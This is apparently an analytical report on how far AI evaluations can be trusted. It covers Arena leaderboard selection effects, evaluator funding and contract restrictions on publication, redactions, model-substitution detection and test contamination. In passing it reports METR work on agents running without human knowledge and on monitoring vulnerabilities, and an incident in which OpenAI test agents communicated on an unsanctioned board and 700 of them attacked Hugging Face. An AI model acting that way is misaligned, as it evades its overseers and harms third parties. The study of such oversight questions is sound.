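A variant that really is better than the others keeps that advantage when fresh votes are collected. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and s is again ten. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the best of them will be about 45 points above the family's average. Real differences account for four fifths of the variance, so fresh votes will remove only the roughly nine points that are due to luck and leave about 36.

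Arena does not consider this a problem. In its note on the simulation, it describes helping to select the best model as "part of a benchmark's job". That is a good answer for someone choosing a product, because the released model is the one voters prefer and its score is accurate.

Private testing can mislead someone comparing developers. If one developer tests 27 variants and publishes the best, a rival that enters only one variant will typically score 16 points lower, even if the rival's variants are 20 points better on average. The ranking would be fairer if both developers had the same chance to test, so it matters whether small labs knew about private testing and could get it.

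#### Tuning to the voters

A developer can also use Arena's data to train models that suit Arena voters. Collecting more votes cannot reveal this, because the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones. Meta's experimental Llama 4 model is the best-known example. Arena's organisers called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and The Decoder reported that the version without this tuning did significantly worse.

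To measure how much Arena's data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena. They compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
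|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result does not show a gain on Arena. The objection is fair because, although rankings on ArenaHard closely match those on Arena, with a correlation of 98.6%, the match might not hold for a model trained to score well with the judge. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena's data can help a model handle Arena's prompts, but weaker evidence of how many points the model would gain from real voters.

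Private tests make it easier to tune models to a leaderboard because developers receive more prompts with each variant they test. When Singh and colleagues went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts also help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's organisers argued that if private testing helps developers optimise for "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is persuasive if Arena's voters resemble the people who will use the model. Singh and colleagues doubt that they do, because the voters are disproportionately software developers and Arena limited the length of prompts. An improvement that pleases these voters may be of little use to a hospital or a law firm.

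No statistical correction is available for tuning. Yang and Chen's method can adjust for a developer picking from a set of variants fixed in advance, but it does not cover variants the developer creates in response to benchmark feedback.

### Arena's policy since April 2026

Arena has changed its rules several times since the dispute. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April, limits the leaderboard to publicly available models. A model qualifies if its weights are open or if it is available through a public API or a widely accessible service such as ChatGPT.

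A model can also qualify through an early release on Arena itself. The developer must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score's publication, keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days and confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can retest it.

Arena lists a score once it has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model from testing at any time, but testing of a public model cannot be stopped once it has begun, even if the model is doing badly.

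If a model was tested anonymously before its release, Arena marks its score as "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. This label dates from September 2025 and is in one respect stricter than the May 2025 policy it replaced, under which LMArena (2025) called a score "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer that tested ten variants could expect to gain 15 points by luck at s = 10, but its score would not have been labelled provisional.

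Other rules have become looser or less precise. The 2025 policy required 2,000 fresh votes before the label came off, while the current one requires "enough". Public models usually needed 3,000 votes to be listed, unless their position was clear earlier, and the minimum is now 1,000. Picking the highest scorer from 27 equally good variants would inflate its score by an average of about 22 points at 1,000 votes, compared with 13 at 3,000. LMArena also promised in 2025 to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard. Arena now commits only to releasing "a fraction of the data", although it maintains that anyone can audit the ranking with what it publishes.

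A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is undated but refers to agent mode, and the leaderboard for agents opened in June 2026. This version narrows model eligibility to "first-party foundation models" that are available worldwide. It also drops a sentence that let developers choose a system prompt used to test a public model. The rules on private variants are essentially unchanged.

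Singh and colleagues had recommended five changes, and the current policy adopts some of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private scores only to the developer | Not adopted |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | All developers may test several variants, within Arena's capacity | Open to everyone, but with no fixed limit |
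| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire models that are outdated, unavailable or worse value | Not adopted |
| Choose battles that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with adjustments | Partly adopted |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list | Adopted |

The policy addresses the complaint about silent removals and makes private testing openly available to all. The "preliminary" label also warns readers that luck affects early scores. Arena has not dealt with unequal access to data in the same way. It reweights votes so that showing one model more often does not bias the scores, but that model's developer still receives more prompts. Arena also still shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models. The only limit on variants is "capacity", so Arena decides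 case by case how many a company may test.

#### Remedies that remain

The strongest recommendation, to publish every private score, would show readers how many attempts preceded a result. It would also reveal the performance of products that a company may never release, and Arena has always published scores only for models that people can use. A limit on the number of variants would be easier to accept, but it would not remove all the luck. Even with three equally good variants, the best score is on average eight points too high when s is ten.

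Neither change would stop a developer from releasing several nearly identical models and letting each collect public votes. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Hays and colleagues simulated this with Arena's published scores from January 2026 and found that some models rose by seven or more places with one extra copy.

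Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models before voting begins. Arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score of any model that its developer had ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model, A and B, and ranks A above B. If A scores 1,210 and B scores 1,225, B's score falls to 1,210. If A scores higher, neither score changes. Either way, the developer's best score equals A's, so the second copy brings almost no advantage. However, a developer may not know which of its models is better, and a wrong guess would lower the better model's score. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the cap only where the models' margins of error overlap.

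Yang and Chen recommend the simpler step of asking each developer how many candidates it tested and for a record showing that it chose them before seeing any feedback. They warn that a stated number does not prove the developer followed that procedure. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three of the leads were statistically significant, even before correcting for private testing. Showing most neighbouring models as tied would therefore be more accurate than correcting their order. For the few clear leads, the number of private variants would help readers judge how much to trust them. Arena already has this number for tests on its own site and could publish it without relying on the developer's word.

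## Money, confidentiality agreements and the right to publish

On Arena, a developer can withhold the scores of its weaker variants. When it invites an outside evaluator to test an unreleased model, it can sometimes withhold the whole report. It can also influence what the evaluator writes without changing the test, because it may pay the evaluator, it decides whether to invite the evaluator again, and its contract may give it control over publication.

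### Who pays for the test

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* rules out any payment for the organisation's assessments. METR relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and has a small contract from the European AI Office. It turns down donations by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. Under an earlier, looser policy described by METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, METR was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

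METR accepts free access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The tokens for one evaluation are worth fairly little, perhaps $10,000 for a time-horizon measurement at the price of UK AISI's long hacking runs. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Everyday research and programming probably use many more tokens than the evaluations do. METR could pay for those tokens out of its donations, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

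SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses which in its public reports. OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor. Neither organisation makes payment depend on the result.

Under that rule, an evaluator can't earn more by calling a model safe, but it may still worry about losing the next contract. Suppose an evaluator has an annual income of $2 million, and one developer pays it $200,000 for each of four evaluations that year. No fee depends on a result, but 40% of the evaluator's income depends on that developer hiring it again. Readers would therefore learn more from the developer's share of the evaluator's income than from a statement that the developer paid for the evaluation. An evaluator can avoid this problem by refusing payment from developers, but only one with generous donors can afford to, and donors may have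 their own views about AI.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose separating evaluators' fees from the company being tested. They cite as a warning Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

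Under the plan, each leading developer would pay a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05%, into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie put the top companies' spending at $19 billion to $100 billion each in 2025. At 0.05%, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

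The fund improves on direct payment because an assessor that annoyed one developer would still get its fee and could be sent to another company next time. But the plan starts as voluntary, with the developers' own Frontier Model Forum convening the first members, so a company that disliked the results could stop contributing. Rotation is also expensive when few organisations can do the work and each needs time to learn a developer's systems.

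The larger gap is access to the models. Koivula and Tlaie insist that assessors must have enough access, but the fund would not control any models. Each developer could still turn an assessor away unless the contributors agreed in advance to admit whomever the fund chose.

### The hope of another invitation

METR's list of model evaluation reports had 15 entries by September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three cover models with downloadable weights from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator can test a public model without permission but needs the developer's agreement to test one before release.

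METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR was unusually frank in acknowledging that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

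Dropping a claim one can't defend is ordinary editing. Avoiding comparisons is a bigger concession, because the only organisation that has looked inside all four companies then gives readers less help in judging which is more careful.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

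METR's published work is some evidence against the idea that it softens its criticism of developers. In March 2026 it reported new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report. Anthropic also let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and gave a METR team employee-like access in October.

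METR kept its access after criticizing Anthropic in this way. But Anthropic could answer the criticism by rewriting a document or repairing a monitor, and nobody yet knows how a developer would treat an evaluator whose findings threatened a launch. METR does not present itself as a check on launches, and says it never meant to claim that it audits companies or provides "meaningful oversight".

Employee-like access can also make evaluators dependent on the developer. Anthropic wants evaluators who are neither financially nor operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the METR team's equipment and workspace. This makes sense for security because it keeps sensitive files on Anthropic's machines, but if the relationship ended, METR would lose its working tools along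 with its access.

### What OpenAI's contracts let an evaluator publish

In November 2025, OpenAI released contract excerpts that show how legal terms can control publication. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and took them from its agreements with several outside parties. The evaluator is the "Supplier" in some passages and the "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in another, so a given evaluator may have signed only some of these terms.

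One passage lets the evaluator use its work in research and academic publications, but only for non-commercial purposes. The evaluator must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and must submit the work to OpenAI for written approval before publishing or disclosing it. Even a paper that contains nothing confidential therefore needs approval.

The contract defines confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models, their outputs and any work the evaluator "created or discovered" by using them. If an evaluator tests an unreleased model with its own questions and software, the score is therefore OpenAI's confidential information. A separate passage adds all of the evaluator's work product and the contract's terms to the definition.

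Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on when the evaluator proposes to publish, not on when the test took place. Once the public can use the tested checkpoint, its outputs no longer fall under this part of the definition. But the definition treats every version and snapshot separately. OpenAI does not normally release early checkpoints or helpful-only versions, so their outputs stay confidential however long customers have been using the finished product. Evaluators need some of these versions to estimate the most a model can do.

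The passage about the "Researcher" is more generous. It exempts research findings from confidentiality if they come from a generally available version, and it lifts confidentiality from everything except trade secrets two years after disclosure. If SecureBio's contract had included this clause, SecureBio could have published what it learned about GPT-5.5 in April 2026, apart from trade secrets, without permission starting in April 2028. By then the information would be mostly of historical interest, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol about two months after GPT-5.5.

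| Material | Could the evaluator publish it under these terms? |
|---|---|
| Test questions it already had before the contract | Yes |
| Results from a version that the public can use | Yes under one passage, but another requires written approval |
| Results from an early checkpoint or a helpful-only model | With written approval, or after two years if that clause applies and no trade secret is involved |
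| OpenAI's internal findings, or a conclusion that reveals them | With written approval, or after two years on the same terms |
| The terms of the contract | With permission, or once OpenAI has made them public |
| The fact that OpenAI refused approval | The excerpts give no right to disclose it |

The approval clause lists no permitted grounds for refusal, so it is broader than the check for confidentiality and accuracy that OpenAI describes. The excerpts also set no deadline for an answer, so a company with such a contract could keep an awkward report unpublished by delaying its reply. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this, and the company points to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after its review. But if OpenAI had blocked a report, the same terms could have kept the refusal secret.

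The excerpts allow an evaluator to disclose information without OpenAI's approval only when a law or court order requires it. The evaluator must then try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

### An informal promise and a legal right

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not involve approving conclusions about safety. METR was also free to publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on public information.

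OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information was broader than this understanding, and some of METR's most important conclusions depended on material from OpenAI. METR relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores when it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It was also somewhat reassured about OpenAI's ability to catch a dangerously misaligned model, partly because OpenAI had told it about incidents inside the company.

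Both conclusions were fairly comfortable for OpenAI. If the same material had pointed to a serious danger, OpenAI could lawfully have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion to the extent that the material was still private. Readers should therefore give the reassuring conclusions somewhat less weight, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

The terms also vary between projects. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, and METR said at the time that this was true of no other report on its website. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later said that the review had removed, among other things, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of the assurance checklist (the claims METR had asked OpenAI to confirm) and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

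The four companies had no right to approve the public text of the *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. They could remove or anonymise their own non-public information, and they received a draft one week before publication as a courtesy. The better terms METR had won for the report did not carry over to its post on GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, which again needed OpenAI's approval.

### Removing a fact or blocking a finding

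Developers have good reasons to see a report before the public does. Anthropic points out that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can also get a fact wrong. METR itself considers review reasonable, because a developer that could not check for leaks would share less.

To correct errors, a developer needs to see a draft and comment on it, as the four companies did with the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR made minor edits to that report for accuracy. To keep trade secrets or dangerous details from being published, the developer needs the power to remove particular passages. Neither purpose requires a right to approve the whole publication.

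SecureBio's rules come closest to this division. Developers may identify confidential business information but may not use redactions to hide unfavourable findings. SecureBio published its unflattering result on GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals.

But a policy on an evaluator's website does not override a contract the evaluator has signed. SecureBio's rule binds a developer only if the contract includes it. If the contract leaves it out, SecureBio would have to either turn down the work or accept that the developer could legally do what the policy forbids.

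| Arrangement | Developer's power over the text | What the evaluator tells readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published excerpts | Written approval of publications | No right to disclose a refusal |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval of the post, informally limited to confidentiality | METR described the arrangement in a note |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Removal of non-public information, no approval | Redactions that METR considers highly relevant to its conclusions |
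| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Removal of non-public information | Whether redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them |
| SecureBio's policy | Removal of confidential business information, but not of unfavourable findings | Whether redactions materially affect the conclusions |

#### When the secret is the evidence

Some information is both a trade secret and a finding. For example, the rate at which a filter misses dangerous requests is useful to attackers and sensitive for the company, but nobody can judge the safeguards without it. If a rule protects confidential information and also forbids concealing bad results, its two parts conflict over whether this rate can be published, and somebody has to decide which part applies.

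METR met this problem in its October 2026 study of Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. The explanation is plausible, since a competitor would want to know exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

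The loss matters more than usual here because much of the redacted evidence, as METR acknowledged, had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

An evaluator that has read the private material can still tell the public something about it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report differed. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", a correction no outsider could have made from the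 public text.

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. It assessed the cuts by stated criteria (scope, justification, balance and materiality), which is a better basis for trust than a bare assurance that nothing important is missing.

An evaluator can sometimes publish embarrassing findings even when the company has a right to redact them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account of the incident. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR still reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. METR said that,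 apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. However, the attack was already known outside OpenAI, so silence would have been harder than it is after a private test.

### Reports that nobody can count

If developers approve favourable reports more readily than unfavourable ones, the published reports are too favourable as a group, even when each is accurate. Suppose a developer arranges ten evaluations, six favourable and four not, and approves all six favourable reports but only two of the others. Readers see eight reports, 75% of them favourable, although only 60% of the evaluations were.

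More generally, let q be the true share of favourable reports, a the chance that the developer approves a favourable one, and b the chance that it approves an unfavourable one. The share of favourable reports among those published is then

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

If a and b are equal, this reduces to q, so a developer that blocks both kinds at the same rate does not distort the share readers see. In the example, a is 1 and b is 0.5, and readers see 75%. They would also see 75% if the true share were 75% and the developer had approved everything, so they cannot distinguish the two cases using only the published reports.

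A count of all the evaluations would narrow the range. If readers knew there had been ten, they would know that two reports were missing. The true share of favourable reports would then be between 60%, if both missing reports were unfavourable, and 80%, if both were favourable.

Outsiders cannot currently produce that count. A contract like OpenAI's makes its own terms confidential, and METR assigns confidentiality levels to its relationships with developers as well as to what it learns from them. The pilot behind the *Frontier Risk Report* let companies withdraw without public notice. System cards don't provide the count either, because the developer decides which outside tests to mention.

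METR's list has no model evaluation reports between those on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. There may be nothing missing, because METR was busy with other published work in those months, including the *Frontier Risk Report*. But readers can't tell from the list whether METR also tested an unreleased model and published no report on it.

Sometimes the public learns that a test took place but not how the model performed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini using encryption that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that no safety score for Gemini was made public. The exercise was partly a trial of the method, so publication may never have been the aim.

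Anthropic did better with Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card recorded Apollo's decision not to give a formal assessment. Without that entry, readers would have noticed at most that Apollo was absent. Developers could include such an entry for every outside organisation that had access, whether or not it produced a report. Evaluators could also disclose how many evaluations they begin and how many reports they publish each year, although a small evaluator's totals might reveal a confidential client.

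A list in the system card would disclose little sensitive information, since the model is public by then. But it would leave out models that a developer never releases, along with any evaluations that helped persuade the developer not to release them.

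## Checking which model was tested and whether it had seen the test

Even an evaluator that is free to publish everything relies on two promises from the developer: that it will release the model the evaluator tested, and that it did not train that model on the test questions. Evaluators can partly check both from outside, because breaking either promise can leave traces in the model's answers.

### Why the released model may differ

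Most of the reasons a released model differs from the tested one are innocent. A developer may keep training the model after the last checkpoint the evaluator tested, or add safeguards because of what the evaluator found. It may also compress the model by storing its weights less precisely (quantization), which makes it cheaper to run but slightly changes its answers.

Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. A developer unaware of such bugs could honestly but wrongly assure an evaluator that nothing had changed.

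A developer could also swap versions on purpose. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* points out that the version that does best in a safety test may not be the one that sells best, which gives the developer a reason to submit one and release the other. It compares this with Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

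### The Llama 4 mismatch

The best-documented mismatch between the model tested and the model released involved Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta announced the model in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 on the LMArena leaderboard, which put it in second place. The announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model fell from second place to fifth when LMArena corrected for style. LMArena also added the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The fall in rank probably exaggerates the difference in quality, since The Decoder notes that models' scores often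 differed only slightly.

Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but not that it had tuned the model to please voters. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said users were reporting uneven quality because services were still setting the model up. That may explain some poor results elsewhere, but not the gap on LMArena, where Meta had acknowledged using a separate version. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

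Outsiders could show the mismatch within days because Meta had published the standard version's weights. If the model had been closed, they could have examined it only through the developer's interface.

### What a written confirmation adds

By April 2026, Arena required developers that release a model early on its site to confirm in writing that the public version would be identical. This makes it harder for a developer to excuse a mismatch as a misreading of the rules, but it doesn't help anyone detect one. Arena does not explain in its policy how it would establish that two versions differ, and the only penalty it sets out is temporary removal from the leaderboard.

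Developers that test a model anonymously and release it later don't have to give this confirmation. Arena instead collects new votes on the public version, in effect retesting it. With 3,000 votes before release and 3,000 after, the standard error is about six points for each score and about nine for the difference between them. A change would have to be about 25 points, or roughly eight places on the leaderboard, for someone comparing the two scores to have an 80% chance of noticing it.

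*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* suggests giving every version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how it works. Readers could then see whether two reports, or a report and a product, concern the same version. This would be easy to do and would clear up a lot of unintentional confusion. But the developer would assign the identifiers, so without further proof they would be another kind of written confirmation from the developer.

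### Retesting after release

An evaluator can also repeat its tests on the public version and compare the results. This works best for the version with safeguards, because developers don't normally release helpful-only models.

An unchanged score on one benchmark is weak evidence that the model is unchanged. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with compressed copies of themselves. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the general knowledge test MMLU, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. Compressing the smaller Llama 3 8B lowered its MMLU score by less than half a point but its score on a mathematics test by about five points.

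Asking a model for its name is also a weak check, because a hidden instruction can tell it to give another one. Comparing answers for exact matches doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with settings that always choose the most likely next token. The services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A useful test has to allow for this variation and still detect a different model.

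#### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples of text. The tester sends the same 25 prompts to both interfaces, collects about ten answers per prompt from each, and compares the answers in pairs. For each pair, the test counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. It then calculates

D = (average matches within A) + (average matches within B) − 2 × (average matches between A and B).

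Suppose two answers from the same interface match at 12 of 50 positions on average. If answers from different interfaces also match at 12, D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at 10, D is 4. To find out whether 4 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate D each time. The tester reports a difference if the original D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, which limits false alarms to 5%.

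The power of such a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured this power for several kinds of change.

| Change to the model | Power |
|---|---|
| Compression, or a watermark hidden in the text | 77.4% (median) |
| Further training on 1,000 examples | Over 50% after one pass through the examples |
| Replacement by an unrelated model | 100% |
| Replacement by a close relative, such as Llama 3.1 8B by Llama 3.1 70B | About 75% |

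"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial interfaces that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published, and some were further from the original than a different model would have been. Each test cost less than a dollar.

An evaluator could use this method without seeing any weights, by saving 250 short answers from the checkpoint before release and comparing them with 250 from the public version. The results for further training and close relatives are the most relevant, because a developer that changes a model before launch will usually release something very similar. The test would miss a substantial share of such changes.

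#### Partial substitution and honest differences

Later researchers have mostly studied a different case, in which a company resells access to a model and secretly sends some requests to a cheaper one. Their results still show how easily a test like this can fail. Cai and colleagues found that when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, which is no better than chance because the test also raises false alarms 5% of the time. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed copy.

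Repeated prompts are also easy to recognise, so a dishonest provider could send them to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by asking each question only once, using prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. They generate many answers to the same question with their own copy of the model, score all the answers by how predictable they are under that copy, and note where the provider's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so too many answers near the top or bottom indicate a different model. With the same number of requests, this test had more power than model equality testing in every setting they tried.

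Both tests become less sensitive when they have to allow for legitimate changes by the provider. A provider may legitimately change how randomly a model picks its words, penalise repetition or add a system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted both tests so that such changes would not raise an alarm. Neither test then had any power to detect a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to another model. The company's own method first adjusts for shifts that affect all the answers, then counts individual answers that still look out of place. Its power to detect 10% substitution ranged from 33% to 100% across its four main settings, and each test cost less than 16 cents in fees.

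The method performed worst in the case most relevant to pre-deployment evaluation, in which the model's own developer served the previous version in its place. The power was 42% for short answers and zero for long ones. Like the rank-based test, the method also needs the weights of the model that the provider claims to be serving, which an outside evaluator of a closed model does not have.

Some tests of resellers do cover closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares services with stored fingerprints of models, including members of the Claude and GPT families. The fingerprint of a closed model has to come from an interface the tester already trusts, usually the developer's own, so the comparison can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing on resellers, warns against treating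 a pass as certification, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

#### Watching for changes without the weights

Chauvin and colleagues' method suits outside evaluators better because it needs only saved answers. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. Even at the setting with the least randomness, the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which the model outputs only one of them.

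If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a prompt, three new samples will all match a quarter of the time, so a test with only one prompt would raise too many false alarms. With five such prompts, all five would show three matching answers only about once in a thousand checks. Chauvin and colleagues use five prompts with three samples each, and compare them with 50 earlier samples per prompt.

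In trials on nine small open models, the method gave a changed model a more suspicious score than an unchanged one 90% of the time. Model equality testing did so only 61% of the time at the same cost, which would be $2.20 for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial interfaces for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

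The method needs the first word the model produces, which for a reasoning model is the start of its chain of thought. It failed on two interfaces that hid this text. Developers of the leading closed models often hide the chain of thought from customers, so an evaluator that saw the raw reasoning before release may be unable to run the check afterwards.

A highly sensitive check also has a drawback, because a new safety instruction or a software update could be detected just as a different model would. An evaluator should therefore repeat its main tests when it detects a change, since only those can show whether the change matters. It should also use an ordinary customer account, because a developer could serve the tested version to an account it recognises as the evaluator's.

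Contracts can make a mismatch harder to report. If an evaluator finds that the public version differs from the one it tested, the tested version may still count as unreleased under terms like OpenAI's. The evaluator might then need the developer's approval to publish the evidence.

### Keeping the questions secret

Contamination can inflate a model's score and make its safeguards look stronger than they are. If a developer trains a model to refuse the dangerous requests in an evaluator's test, the model may refuse all of them but still answer similar requests that are worded differently.

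Publishing a test's questions and answers makes contamination more likely, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Keeping them unpublished does not fully solve the problem, because an evaluator using the developer's API must send the questions to the developer's computers. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, keep one set of questions fully private and created a separate "semi-private" set for commercial models, because questions could leak through the API. They tested OpenAI's o3 only on the semi-private set. Some developers offer customers the option of having no data retained, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* found it unclear whether outside evaluations used this option, or whether an evaluator could verify that the developer was honouring it.

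#### SecureBio's precautions

SecureBio backs its ban on training with its questions with several precautions, each of which has gaps.

A canary string is usually a long random code in the files of a test. It helps evaluators find leaks online and lets developers find and remove copies of the test in their training data. Anyone can also give a model the first part of the code and ask for the rest. If the model correctly supplies ten more characters, each with 16 possible values, it has almost certainly seen the code, because the odds of a lucky guess are about one in a trillion.

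A model that can't complete the canary string may still have seen the test, because models don't memorise everything in their training data. The string also doesn't help if someone paraphrases the questions or copies them without it. A developer that records questions arriving through its API won't receive the string unless the evaluator sends it.

Withholding the answers makes leaked questions less useful, but a developer can still pay experts or use a stronger model to solve them. The precaution therefore mostly prevents accidental contamination and makes deliberate contamination more expensive.

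Reporting only summary scores protects the questions less well if the developer can request many scores. If it submits two versions whose answers differ on only one question, and the second scores one point higher, the developer can tell that the second version's answer was correct. An evaluator can prevent this by limiting the number of scored attempts or rounding the results.

SecureBio regularly checks whether models do worse on its holdout questions than on the rest of the test. A model that had learned the shared questions would probably show such a gap.

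The holdout questions have the same problem as ARC-AGI's private set. To test a closed model on them, the evaluator normally has to send them through the developer's API, so they may no longer be secret when the next model is tested. An evaluator could divide the set into parts and use each part only once, but then each comparison would rest on fewer questions.

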